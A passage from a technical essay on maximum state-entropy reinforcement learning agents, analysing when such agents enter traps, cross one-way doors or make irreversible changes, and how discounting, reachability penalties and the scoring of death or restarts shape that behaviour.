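A discounted agent has no last step, but the steps it counts become less and less important. Suppose it steps from the room into the pit with probability ε at each step. The probability that it is still in the room at step t is (1 − ε)^t, so the room's share of the discounted weight is

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t (1 − ε)^t = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γε)

and the pit has the rest:

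d(pit) = γε/(1 − γ + γε)

The best share for the pit is again 1/(n + 1). Setting d(pit) equal to this gives γεn = 1 − γ, or

ε = (1 − γ)/(γn)

For γ = 0.99 and n = 99, the leak rate is 0.000102 per step, and the agent falls after 9,801 steps on average. About 1% of runs are in the pit by step 100 and about 64% by step 10,000. Yet the pit has only 1% of the discounted weight, because most falls happen so late that discounting gives the steps after them almost no weight.

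The average wait before the agent falls is γn times its timescale of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The agent therefore lasts longer in a larger room and falls sooner when there are more pits. With 900 pits instead of one, the best total leak rate at γ = 0.99 is 9.2% per step, and the agent falls after about 11 steps on average.

### Equal scores with different risks

A constant leak is only one way to give the pit 1% of the discounted weight. The agent could use a lottery on the first move, this time with a 1.01% chance of stepping in. Or it could count its steps, stay in the room for 458 of them and then always step in, since all later steps together carry 1% of the weight. At γ = 0.99, all three policies have a discounted across-run entropy of essentially log 100.

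| Policy | In the pit by step 100 | By step 1,000 | By step 10,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery on the first move | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Constant leak | 1% | 10% | 64% | 100% |
| Wait, then enter at step 458 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hazan and colleagues point out that a designer can search only among stationary policies without losing any discounted entropy. But replacing the lottery with its stationary equivalent raises the share of agents that are eventually trapped from 1% to 100%, even though the discounted objective has the same value for both.

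The lottery resembles Krass and Vrieze's older method for meeting long-run targets. As *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) describes it, the agent begins with one policy and later switches to a stationary "tail" policy. In the lottery, the agent takes its risk on the first move, and the tail policy never enters the pit.

Hazan and colleagues' algorithm should produce roughly the lottery. It repeatedly finds the best policy for a reward that is highest in rarely visited states, and adds that policy to a mixture with a small weight. If the mixture rarely visits the pit, the new policy takes the agent straight there and keeps it there. But the agent draws one policy for the whole run, so it gets trapped only in the runs where it draws a policy that heads for the pit.

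The pit's share of the discounted weight depends heavily on how programmers implement the mixture. Mutti and colleagues report that they measured this algorithm's entropy using its original implementation, which draws a new policy from the mixture at every step. If 1.01% of the mixture heads for the pit, an agent that redraws at each step falls in after 99 steps on average. The pit then has half of the discounted weight, compared with 1% if the agent draws only once, at the start.

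### Why a discount factor near 1 is not the long run

As γ rises towards 1, the best constant leak rate falls towards zero, so the policy approaches the long-run ideal of staying out of the trap. But in the long-run average, each of these leaky policies still has an entropy of 0, while the best stationary policy has log 99. The best discounted entropy is log 100 at every discount factor near 1, so its limit is also log 100.

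The jump occurs because d(pit) depends on the ratio of ε to 1 − γ. The pit's share goes to 1 as γ approaches 1 with ε fixed above zero, and to 0 as ε approaches 0 with γ fixed. If ε and 1 − γ shrink in proportion, the share can stay at any value in between, and the entropy maximiser keeps it at exactly 1/(n + 1).

Agents with ordinary rewards don't have this problem. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every finite Markov decision process has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor, and that when the discount factor γ is above it, every policy that is best under discounting is also best in the long run. With fixed rewards, the agent needs to compare only policies that never randomise, and there are finitely many of these. The difference in value between any two of them is a ratio of two polynomials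 in γ, so it is either always zero or changes sign only finitely many times. After the last sign change, the ranking of the policies stays the same as γ approaches 1.

An entropy maximiser chooses among infinitely many leak rates, and no discount factor γ below 1 is high enough to make zero the best choice. A leak rate of one in a million gives more discounted entropy than no leak when γ is below about 0.99996, and less when γ is above that. But at γ = 0.99999, a rate of one in ten million still gives more than no leak, and for any higher γ below 1 there is a smaller rate that does.

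*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives an example in which the limit fails in the opposite direction. An agent can collect a single reward at any step k, worth (k − 1)/k, which grows slightly with waiting. With a lifetime of m steps, the agent does best to collect on the last one. As m grows, that step comes later and later, and the limiting policy never collects anything, even though a reward close to 1 was available. By waiting forever, Hutter's agent loses the whole reward, while the entropy maximiser loses only 0.01 nats. In both cases, the limit of the best policies performs very differently from the policies that lead up to it.

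A designer might therefore optimise the long-run objective directly, as Adamczyk and colleagues recommend. But common learning methods have trouble reaching a policy with no leak. Lee and Ryu (2026), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, note that the long-run average can jump as a policy changes, but only where the probability of some action becomes exactly zero. Many deep-learning agents choose actions through a softmax, which never gives an action zero probability. Lee and Ryu therefore guarantee a policy close to the best of those that give every action some probability, which may be worse than the best overall.

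In the room-and-pit world, every softmax policy therefore has a long-run entropy of 0, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. Under discounting, small policy changes do affect the entropy, but the agent then learns a leak rate above zero.

Discounting is a reasonable approximation to the long run only if the designer also knows how long the agent will operate. Over L steps, the chance of a fall is about L(1 − γ)/n when that chance is small. To keep a robot's risk at 0.1% over a million steps in a room of 99 states, the designer would need a timescale of about ten million steps, or a discount factor of 0.9999999. If the timescale only equals the robot's working life, the chance of a fall is about 1%.

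### Running past the training horizon

The same mismatch arises when an agent trained for a fixed number of steps keeps running. Mutti and colleagues describe their horizon as a setting for the exploration phase that need not match the length of any later run. If an agent follows the plan that is optimal for 1,000 steps but runs for 10,000, it spends 990 steps in the room and 9,010 in the pit. Its entropy over the whole run is 0.78 nats, or 2.2 effective states. About 18% of agents following the stationary policy with the best across-run entropy for a 1,000-step horizon would be in the pit after 10,000 steps.

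Pardo and colleagues observed this kind of behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. When the robot's input included the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end of a 300-step run. This "photo finish", as they call it, gained a little distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the run had continued.

Their remedy is to distinguish between a run that ends because the robot has failed and one that ends because time is up. If time is up, the learning program adds an estimate of the reward the robot would have received by continuing. With this correction, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps (two hours).

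The correction works only if the reward for each state stays fixed, and entropy rewards change with how often the agent visits each state. Suppose a program rewards each state with −log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time spent in that state over recent runs, and the agent spent 0.01% of its time in the pit. A step in the pit then earns 9.2, while a step in the room earns about 4.6. If the program extends these rewards past the time limit, its estimate is highest for an agent that enters the pit immediately and stays. To apply the correction to state entropy, the program would have to estimate how the visitation distribution would change if the run continued.

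### Planning again at every step

Many controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take only the first step and then plan again. In the room-and-pit world, suppose an agent plans this way to maximise the entropy of the next 1,000 steps and ignores the steps it has already taken. It always plans to enter the pit after 990 steps. Each time it takes a step in the room, its new plan again delays entry by 990 steps, so it never enters. The same holds for any look-ahead of at least three steps, counting the current one, because entering immediately is never the best plan.

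Hutter describes such agents as changing their minds, since they keep planning an action and never carry it out. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows this in a simulation. At each step, the agent planned to take a small immediate reward once more and then leave for a larger, delayed one. Since it made the same plan every time, it stayed with the small reward indefinitely. Geometric discounting (a constant factor γ per step) prevented this behaviour in every case tested. The inconsistency is a defect in an agent with ordinary rewards, but it keeps the entropy maximiser out of the pit.

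This protection is reliable only when the best plan always puts the pit last, as it does under within-run entropy. Under discounted across-run entropy, the three policies in the table have essentially the same score, so the outcome depends on which one the planner chooses. At γ = 0.99, an agent that plans each time to wait 458 steps never enters the pit. If it chooses the constant leak each time, it falls in after 9,801 steps on average. If it chooses the lottery, it draws lots again at every step and falls in after about 99 steps on average.

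Memory also changes the result. Jain and colleagues have their agent choose each action by adding the visits it has already made to those it expects to make, and computing the entropy of the total. They use this rule for runs of fixed length, where it leads to the plan with the pit at the end. Suppose instead that the agent always looks T steps ahead and has already spent t steps spread evenly over the room. The best total number of steps in the pit is then (t + T)/(n + 1). As long as this is less than T, the agent can postpone them. Once it reaches T, the agent needs all its remaining planned steps in the pit and has to enter at once:

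(t + T)/(n + 1) ≥ T, or t ≥ nT

With n = 99, an agent with a look-ahead of 1,000 steps enters the pit at step 99,000, and one with a look-ahead of ten enters at step 990. The longer the agent explores the room, the more underrepresented the pit becomes in its history, until it enters. The agent with the 1,000-step look-ahead plans to stay for 1,000 steps but can never leave. After a million steps, its entropy has fallen to 0.78 nats, the same as for the agent that ran ten times past its training horizon.

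A designer can prevent this by limiting the agent's memory. If the agent counts only its last M steps, t never exceeds M, so the agent stays out indefinitely if M is less than nT. A look-ahead that grows with the agent's age also works. Hutter discusses discount sequences that make an agent more farsighted as it ages, though for ordinary rewards. If a re-planning agent at step t always looked t steps ahead, the condition for entering would be t ≥ 99t, which is never true. In this world, any look-ahead that stays above about 1% of the agent's age is enough, but the required percentage rises as the room gets smaller.

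## One-way doors and irreversible changes that add states

A pit is the smallest region in which an agent can get stuck. Suppose instead that the agent starts in a room of n states, with a one-way door to a separate region of m states. The agent can move freely on either side of the door but can never come back through it. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of skiers, who take care not to go down into a valley that has no lift back up. Whether a maximum state-entropy agent would go down depends on how many states the valley contains.

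### Comparing the two sides

If an agent's stationary policy keeps risking the door, then over an endless run it spends all its long-run time on the far side. Its entropy is then at most log m, where m is the number of states beyond the door, compared with log n if it never leaves the room's n states. The agent therefore crosses if m is greater than n. With 100 states in the room and 900 beyond the door, crossing raises the entropy from 4.61 nats to 6.80. The same reasoning keeps the agent out of the pit, which is the special case m = 1. The objective doesn't penalize the permanent loss of the room's 100 states, so the agent would cross even if there were only 101 states beyond the door.

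Maximising within-run entropy doesn't prevent this. It kept the agent out of all 900 pits in the earlier example because each run could end in only one pit. But the agent can visit 900 connected states in a single run, so when m is greater than n, it goes through the door in every endless run.

Chen, Li and Yin (2022), in *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks*, plan routes for robots whose movements should be hard for an attacker to predict. They maximise the entropy rate, the long-run average of path entropy per step, rather than state entropy. Their method finds the most unpredictable way to move within each region that the robot can roam forever, then works out how the robot should pass from one region to another.

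Suppose each of the 100 room states offers four moves to different states, while the 900 states beyond the door form a ring that the agent can only walk clockwise. The highest entropy rate is log 4, or 1.39 nats per step, in the room and zero in the ring. An agent that maximises the entropy rate stays in the room, while one that maximises state entropy leaves. If there were instead only five states beyond the door, with moves from each to all five, the highest rate there would be log 5, or 1.61 nats per step. The entropy-rate agent would then leave and the state-entropy agent would stay. Chen and colleagues also let the designer set a task that the robot must complete with certainty, such as never entering a given region. That could keep either agent from going through the door, but it is a safety rule separate from the entropy objective.

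### How long the agent waits at the door

Under discounting, the best across-run policy divides the counted time in proportion to the number of states on each side, so the far side should get a share of m/(n + m). The leak rate that achieves this is a general form of the one for the pit:

ε = (1 − γ)m/(γn)

The table compares the pit with a door into a smaller region and a door into a larger one. It assumes, as before, that the agent can cover each side evenly.

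| | Room of 99, pit | Room of 900, region of 100 | Room of 100, region of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless run, stationary policy | Never enters | Never crosses | Crosses eventually |
| Endless run, lottery at the start | Enters in 1% of runs | Crosses in 10% of runs | Crosses in 90% of runs |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | Enters after 9,801 steps on average | Crosses after 891 steps on average | Crosses after 11 steps on average |
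| 1,000-step run | Enters after 990 steps | Crosses after 900 steps | Crosses after 100 steps |

With a discount or a deadline, the agent goes through the door even when the far side is smaller, and the sizes affect only when it crosses. If the far side is more than 99 times as large as the room, the formula gives a leak rate above 1 at γ = 0.99, so the agent crosses on its first move.

The wait gets longer as γ approaches 1, even when the far side is larger. At γ = 0.9999, the agent in the room of 100 states waits 1,111 steps on average before it moves to the region of 900. Every discounted policy of this kind eventually crosses, so its long-run entropy is log 900. But the leak rate approaches zero as γ approaches 1, and the limiting policy, with a leak rate of exactly zero, stays in the room and has a long-run entropy of only log 100. The limiting policy is therefore worse in the long run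 than the policies leading up to it, whereas for the pit it was better.

### Fewer options, more coverage

An agent that moves to a larger region can keep revisiting more states, but it can't reach any that it couldn't reach before. From the room of 100 states, it could reach all 1,000 states in the world, and from the far side it can reach only 900. As long as the rules of the world stay the same, no action can add to the states an agent can reach, because anything it can reach afterwards was already reachable through that action.

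The loss of options can be small when measured by Turner and colleagues' power, which is the average reward an agent could obtain in the future if it acted optimally for each of many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent can move in one step to any state still open to it and stay there. With k states open, its power is k/(k + 1). Going through the door lowers its power from 0.9990 to 0.9989, while falling into the pit lowers it from 0.99 to 0.5.

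Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the two states' power differs by at most 1 − γ for rewards in this range. For a far-sighted agent, whose γ is close to 1, a single step can therefore cause a large loss of power only if the agent cannot undo it in one step. But an irreversible step may reduce power very little, as in the door example.

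Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time could return to its home state with probability at least δ. The probability of a recall falls by a factor of γ at each step, as do the weights in discounted entropy. If both use the same γ, the chance that the agent can return is the fraction of its discounted time spent in the room, n/(n + m). For the best discounted policies in the table, that is 99% with the pit, 90% with the smaller region and 10% with the larger one. A designer who set δ at 95% would accept the agent's behaviour around the pit but reject it at both doors.

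The far side of a one-way door can also offer more variety without offering more to learn. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup, the agent permanently chooses either an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns the display off, or a play mode, which keeps random digits and colours on the display. If the agent is rewarded for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy over 64 or more steps chooses play mode. Inspection is more informative, because an agent that already knows how the display behaves could generate such digits and colours itself. This reward is based on counts rather than state entropy, but it also favours the more varied side of an irreversible choice.

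### A switch that changes only a record

Some irreversible changes, like breaking the vase, don't affect the agent's movement. Suppose the room has 99 positions and a switch that the agent can throw once and never reset. The switch only changes a bit in the state description from 0 to 1, so there are 198 states.

With a deadline, the agent does best to throw the switch halfway through the run. It can then spend equal time in all 198 states, which raises its entropy by log 2, or 0.69 nats, about 69 times as much as the pit can add. Even throwing the switch on the last step helps. If the agent spends ten steps in each position of a 990-step run, changing the bit for one of those 990 steps raises its entropy by at least 0.0023 nats, according to the bound from Akshay and colleagues.

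The switch acts as a one-way door into a copy of the room. Setting m = n in the leak-rate formula gives ε = (1 − γ)/γ, so at γ = 0.99 the agent flips the switch after 99 steps on average.

Over an infinite horizon, an agent with a stationary policy is indifferent to throwing the switch, as it was to breaking the vase. If its learning method leaves every action with some probability, as Mutti and Restelli's does, the agent eventually throws the switch, and this doesn't lower its long-run entropy. A tiny side effect would break the tie. The agent would never throw the switch if doing so made one position unreachable, and would always throw it eventually if doing so opened up one new position.

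### Ten switches

Ten such switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. But the agent can throw each switch only once, so a single run can pass through at most 11 settings, from none thrown to all ten. The switches can therefore add at most log 11, or 2.40 nats, to the entropy of one run. Across many runs, the agent can throw different combinations, so the switches can add up to 10 log 2, or 6.93 nats.

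To gain the full log 11, the agent has to spend an equal share of the run in each of the 11 settings, so it has thrown all ten switches by the end. In a run of 1,089 steps, it could visit all 99 positions once in each setting if throwing a switch took no extra time. An agent that pools endless runs can reach the across-run maximum by throwing a random subset of the switches, five on average, in the first few steps and leaving the rest alone forever. In this case, the agent that maximises within-run entropy up to a deadline makes twice as many irreversible changes, on average, as the one that pools endless runs.

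The within-run plan is simple here only because movement is easy. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy for a single run is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every environment. An agent in a more complicated house might miss the best schedule, but it would still gain entropy from each switch it threw early enough to use the new setting.

With a hundred switches, the agent could gain log 101, or 4.62 nats, in a single run, slightly more than it can get from moving around the room.

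### A broken cup

An ordinary accident can combine the door and the switch. Suppose a robot can put a cup in any of ten places. If the robot drops the cup, it breaks into a base, a side and a handle, each of which can go in any of the ten places. The intact cup has ten arrangements, and the pieces have 10³ = 1,000. The robot's position multiplies both numbers by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

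Breaking the cup is therefore a one-way door into a region 100 times as large. Over an endless run, a robot that can keep rearranging the pieces gains log 100, or 4.61 nats, by breaking it, and the gain is the same within a single run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the leak-rate formula gives 1.01, so the robot should break the cup at the first opportunity.

The result changes if the robot cannot pick up the pieces. They stay where they fall, so breaking the cup cuts its contribution to long-run within-run entropy from log 10 to 0, which gives the robot a reason to keep the cup whole. Across runs, however, the pieces could land in 1,000 different arrangements. If each were equally likely, the best lottery would break the cup in 99% of runs, just as it sends most runs into pits when there are many pits.

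*REVERSAL-BENCH* simulates accidents in which an object falls off a table and out of a robot arm's reach, a wire bends too far to straighten, a cloth tears, or loose grains scatter. The robots had tasks to complete and were not maximising state entropy, so their behaviour does not show what an entropy maximiser would do. An entropy maximiser's incentive to avoid each accident would depend on whether the accident removes or adds states it can reach. The robot can no longer move the fallen object, which removes states. Tearing the cloth adds states if the robot can still move both halves, because they can lie in more arrangements than the whole cloth. The effect of scattering the grains depends on whether the robot can still push them around afterwards.

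Some evidence suggests that curious robots favour disorderly outcomes. Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, note that novelty-seeking methods tend to lead robots to throw, flip and poke objects, where small disturbances lead to very different results. These methods reward outcomes that the robot's model cannot yet predict well, which is a different objective from state entropy.

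Sancaktar and colleagues add a reward for order, so that the robot favours arrangements in which the same positions or distances recur. With this reward, a simulated robot arm built towers and other regular structures from blocks. But the reward would not necessarily stop a robot from breaking a cup, because its simplest version is highest when all the objects are in the same place, as they are in a neat pile of fragments.

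### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

A designer who wants to discourage irreversible changes can compare what the agent can reach now with what it could reach at the start. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the highest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y. With γ_r = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y that any policy can achieve.

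They compare two penalties. With the starting state s₀ as the baseline, the unreachability penalty in the current state s_t is

1 − R(s_t; s₀)

and the relative reachability penalty is

(1/|S|) Σ max(R(s₀; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

where the sum runs over all |S| states. The first penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the start. The second is the average loss of reachability over all states, and an improvement for one state cannot make up for a loss for another.

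The table shows both penalties, with γ_r = 1, for the earlier examples. The entropy column gives the change in the highest long-run entropy a stationary policy can achieve.

| Act | Change in entropy (nats) | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the pit from a room of 99 | −4.60 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Move from 900 states to 100 | −2.20 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Throw one switch | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
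| Move from 100 states to 900 | +2.20 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Break the cup and rearrange the pieces | +4.61 | 1 | 0.01 |

Unlike entropy, neither penalty turns into a reward. Entropy also differs from the penalties in the switch example, where throwing the switch makes half of all states unreachable but leaves long-run entropy the same because an equal number remain. Krakovna and colleagues identify this weakness in empowerment, which can stay constant when an agent destroys one option and creates another. In their example, an agent replaces a dish of sushi with a vase.

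Even so, relative reachability ranks these five acts in the same order as entropy does. Its penalty is n/(n + m), which shrinks as m, the number of states reachable after the act, grows. The penalty for breaking the cup is only 0.01 because the ten intact arrangements are about 1% of the total. To keep the cup safe over an endless run, the designer would have to multiply this penalty by more than 465 before subtracting it from the entropy. For the unreachability penalty, a factor of 4.7 would be enough. Giving more weight to states that people value, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, would help here, but someone would have to tell the agent that intact cups matter.

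The unreachability penalty reaches its maximum after one irreversible act, so an agent that has thrown one switch can throw the other nine without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point about breaking one vase or a hundred. They compared this penalty with relative reachability in a grid world where the agent had to move a box to reach a goal. With the unreachability penalty, the agent took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner, where it was permanently stuck. The agent took a longer route when relative reachability was used, and left the box where it could still be moved back.

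For independent objects, though, the relative reachability penalty also rises quickly towards its maximum. After k of the ten switches, the penalty is 1 − 2^(−k), so the first switch adds 0.5 and the tenth adds only 0.001. Likewise, breaking a hundred separate vases would be penalized only about twice as much as breaking one.

Using the starting state as the baseline can lead an agent to interfere with changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a customer eats a dish when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt. Eating the dish is irreversible, so when relative reachability was measured from the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt. The agent no longer had this incentive when the baseline was the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing.

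### Estimating reversibility from the order of events

Computing reachability exactly requires a map of the world or a simulator. *REVERSAL-BENCH* saves the simulator's state, searches for a way back to the starting conditions and then restores the saved state. A robot outside a simulator cannot do this. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) instead proposes learning reversibility from experience by training a model to put pairs of events in chronological order.

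*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains the idea with a falling glass. The glass is always on the table before it lies shattered on the floor, so the model can order the two events with certainty. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either position may come first. If the model's confidence in the order exceeds a chosen threshold, the method treats the change as irreversible. It would flag the pit, the door, the switch and the cup, regardless of how they affect state entropy.

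The method can also label reversible changes as irreversible. To keep the task manageable, Ferret and his co-authors compare only events that occur close together in time. In the earlier example, an agent walks clockwise around a ring of 100 states. If the model compares only events less than 99 steps apart, each state always comes before its clockwise neighbour in the data. The model would therefore treat every step as irreversible, even though the agent returns to each state on every lap.

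*REVERSAL-BENCH* raises the opposite problem. Once an object is at rest on the floor, every moment looks the same, so the order of moments doesn't show whether the object is stuck or merely still. This matters more for deciding whether a robot needs rescuing than for preventing the fall, where the order is informative because the object was on the table before it was on the floor.

A complete ban on irreversible actions would often be too strict. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, require at least one irreversible move. One version of the method therefore penalizes each irreversible action by a fixed amount, and an agent trained this way solved nearly all the levels. A stricter version rejects irreversible actions and makes the agent choose again.

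The fixed penalty also worked in a world where grass turns brown for good when the agent walks on it. An agent trained only to reach a goal took short cuts and turned some of the grass brown, while one trained with the penalty kept to the path. But the penalty would not restrain an agent that maximises long-run state entropy. Suppose the world has 20 path cells and 80 grass cells. The entropy of the agent's position is at most log 20 (3.00 nats) if it keeps to the path, but can reach log 100 (4.61 nats) if it walks everywhere. The agent is penalised only once for each patch of grass, and 80 such penalties average to zero over an endless run. To save the grass, the designer would need the stricter version or a penalty that continues for as long as the grass stays brown.

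## How death, stopping and restarting are counted

The pit in the room-and-pit world has an entropy of 0 only because it counts as a single state. A robot that falls in can break into pieces, just as a cup can. If the designer recorded where each piece lay, the pit would contain many states, and whether the robot avoided it would depend on how many states it contained.

### Death as disorder

Under the maximum occupancy principle, death is worth nothing because it leaves the agent no choices. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects that death counts as a low-entropy state only in "toy scenarios". When a physical agent dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down, which leads to a state of higher entropy. Death therefore "ought to be attractive" to an entropy maximiser, unless the model separates the agent from its environment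 in advance.

For an agent that maximises state entropy, the objection is correct whenever the state description includes the pieces. Suppose the robot in the room of 99 states can enter a shredder, which leaves three pieces that the wind blows around forever among ten places. The pieces have 1,000 arrangements, so the long-run entropy after shredding can reach log 1,000, or 6.91 nats, compared with 4.60 for touring the room, and the robot does best by shredding itself. Using within-run entropy doesn't change this, because the wind can produce all 1,000 arrangements in a single run. State entropy depends only on which states occur, not on whether the agent's actions cause them.

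The best reply is that the state space should describe what the agent can do and observe. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Kiefer, take this view in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They treat a terminal state as absorbing "from the agent's own perspective", because the agent can no longer act or recover, even if outsiders could repair some of its parts. A shredded robot is then in one state, "gone", even if the wind keeps moving its pieces.

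This reply saves the argument, but it makes the agent's caution depend on which states the designer counts as death. In the cartpole world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a tilt of more than 36 degrees counts as death, although a real cart with a fallen pole could still roll along its track. The usual version of the task sets the limit at 12 degrees, so it would count a tilt of 20 degrees as death, while theirs would not.

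Defining states by what the robot observes doesn't solve the problem either. A broken camera may show static, and even ten pixels switching on and off at random would produce 1,024 different readings and an entropy of 6.93 nats, again more than the robot would get by touring the room. The designer would have to add a rule that readings from a dead robot don't count.

Kiefer's solution is to maximise entropy under the constraint that the agent continues to exist as something distinct from its surroundings. This constraint would keep the robot out of the shredder, but it is a survival rule added to the entropy objective.

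### What a restart does to a pit

In many reinforcement learning experiments, an agent that dies starts again. Christov-Moore and colleagues distinguish this from mortality, where no outside reset brings the agent back. In the room-and-pit world, this difference alone reverses the best policy.

Suppose a technician lifts the robot out of the pit after R steps and returns it to a random room state. If the robot steps into the pit with probability ε at each step in the room, it spends 1/ε steps in the room, on average, for every R steps in the pit. With n room states, the pit's best share of the time is still 1/(n + 1), which gives

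ε = 1/(nR)

With 99 room states and a rescue that takes ten steps, the robot falls into the pit after an average of 990 steps in the room. If the rescue takes 1,000 steps, it falls after an average of 99,000. In both cases, it spends 1% of its time in the pit and reaches an entropy of log 100. This is true even for a stationary policy that maximises within-run entropy over an endless run, although the same combination kept the agent out of the permanent pit.

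The number of falls also depends on whether the program counts the time spent waiting for rescue. If it records only one step per fall, R is effectively 1 and the robot falls after 99 steps in the room. An engineer who stopped recording during 1,000-step repairs would therefore lead the robot to fall a thousand times as often per step of exploring.

Other experiments use episodes of fixed length and end an episode early if the agent falls. If the program fills the missing steps with time in the pit, the agent still does best to fall after 990 steps of a 1,000-step episode. If the program drops the missing steps, within-run entropy is highest, at log 100, when the agent visits each room state once and then falls into the pit, after only 99 steps. Some programs add up a positive reward at each step, so an agent that falls loses the reward it would have collected in the rest of the episode.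 Falling at step 900 loses it about a tenth of the total, however serious the damage would be to a real robot.

A restart can even make death useful to the agent, when dying is the only way back to earlier states. In a corridor of 100 cells connected by one-way doors, with a pit at the far end, an agent without restarts eventually stays in one cell or in the pit for good, so its long-run within-run entropy is 0. If a fall returns the agent to the first cell, it can repeatedly walk the corridor and fall, which gives an entropy of log 101, or 4.62 nats.

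### Agents that avoided dying because it was boring

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. This reward was higher when a learned model failed to predict what would happen next.

Games usually send a signal when an episode ends, and the learning program then values everything afterwards at zero. Burda and colleagues removed this signal because it can reveal how to play. For example, in *Breakout*, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets one point for every step it stays alive can score well without any curiosity.

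The future after death is worth 0 if the agent is trained with the end-of-episode signal, and γV(start), the discounted value of starting again, if it isn't. Without the signal, the agent has a reason to avoid dying only if it expects less from starting again than from carrying on. Burda and colleagues describe death in this setting as "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

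The agents avoided dying because it sent them back to the beginning of the game. They had seen the beginning many times and could predict it well, so they earned little reward there. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated as the ball knocks some out, and running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall.

An agent rewarded with −log d(s) in each state could behave similarly. Every run passes through the opening states, so the agent tends to spend a large share of its time in them and get little reward there. It would have a reason to stay alive if dying sent it back to states it had already visited too often.

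These results suggest that the agents avoided dying because it returned them to a familiar part of the game. They don't show an aversion to irreversible loss, because the agents could always play again. If dying had taken them to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would have encouraged them to die. The reward could also keep an agent in a permanent trap if the trap stayed unpredictable. Burda and colleagues found a related weakness in a maze where the agent controlled a television. The agent could keep earning reward from the changing screen without making progress through the maze.

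Some later experiments did make death permanent. In the cat-and-mouse world of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, a mouse that the cat catches stays dead. But the mouse maximises path entropy rather than state entropy, and its policy comes from a complete model of the world, so it doesn't have to learn about death by dying. Experiments on state entropy still use restarts. In *ELEMENT*, for example, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) return a simulated robot to near its starting point whenever it fails the simulator's health conditions. Christov-Moore and colleagues observe that terminal states in existing simulators are often "arbitrarily designated by the experimenter" and merely lead to the next episode. They propose simulators in which sensors and motors wear out and the agent has to prevent its own breakdown.

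### When a score of zero beats staying alive

Restarts are only one way for a program to misjudge death. Another problem arises when states are continuous, as the position of a robot is. Entropy then takes a different form, called differential entropy:

H(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Here f is the density of the agent's time over positions x. If the agent spreads its time evenly over an interval of length L, the entropy is log L, so its sign depends on the units, as it does for continuous actions. A robot that covers a 20-centimetre track evenly has an entropy of −1.61 nats with position in metres and 3.00 nats with position in centimetres.

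In an exact calculation, getting stuck is still the worst outcome, because the entropy falls towards minus infinity as the robot's range shrinks to a point. But if a programmer gives the terminal state a score of zero, that state scores better than covering the track, which scores −1.61 per step.

Negative values occur in practice. Mutti and colleagues estimated entropies of roughly −4 to −2 for a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. Their method doesn't reward the car for stopping, because it compares batches of fixed-length runs and never scores an ended run as zero. A program that gave the same entropy as a reward at each step and let runs end early would reward the car for stopping.

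Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, studied the effect with action entropy. They used soft actor-critic, which values everything after the end of an episode at zero. In their simplest test, the agent moved along a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 reward per step until it reached the last one. Acting at random gave it about 0.7 nats of entropy, worth 0.14 reward at the entropy weight they used. Each step before the goal therefore earned a net reward of about 0.09, and the agent hardly ever finished. They note that negative entropy can have the opposite effect.

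A two-legged robot also prolonged its episodes, by doing the splits. It earned points for walking forward and lost 100 if it fell. After about a million training steps, it began to do the splits and stay there, collecting entropy rewards until the time limit. The simulator did not count the splits as a fall, so the entropy reward kept the robot out of the trap the programmers had defined but left it in a position where it made no progress.

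As one remedy, Yu, Zhang and Xu tested subtracting a running average from the entropy reward, so that an average step earns zero. This helped on ordinary terrain, where the robot also had a task. For an agent with no other reward, an average step alive would then be worth the same as being dead, which would remove most of the reason to survive.

A better approach is to work out what a terminal state should cost. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote do this for their active inference agent. If the agent's preferences give death a probability P, each step spent dead costs −ln P, and being dead forever costs

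−ln P / (1 − γ)

With P at one in a million and γ = 0.99, the total is 1,382. The experiments used an intermediate value of 100, which corresponds to P = 0.37. A value of zero corresponds to P = 1 and makes death as acceptable as any other state. The same calculation works for state entropy. Under the reward that Bolland and colleagues propose, an agent in the pit gets −4.605 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the program should score a fall as −460.5 rather than 0.

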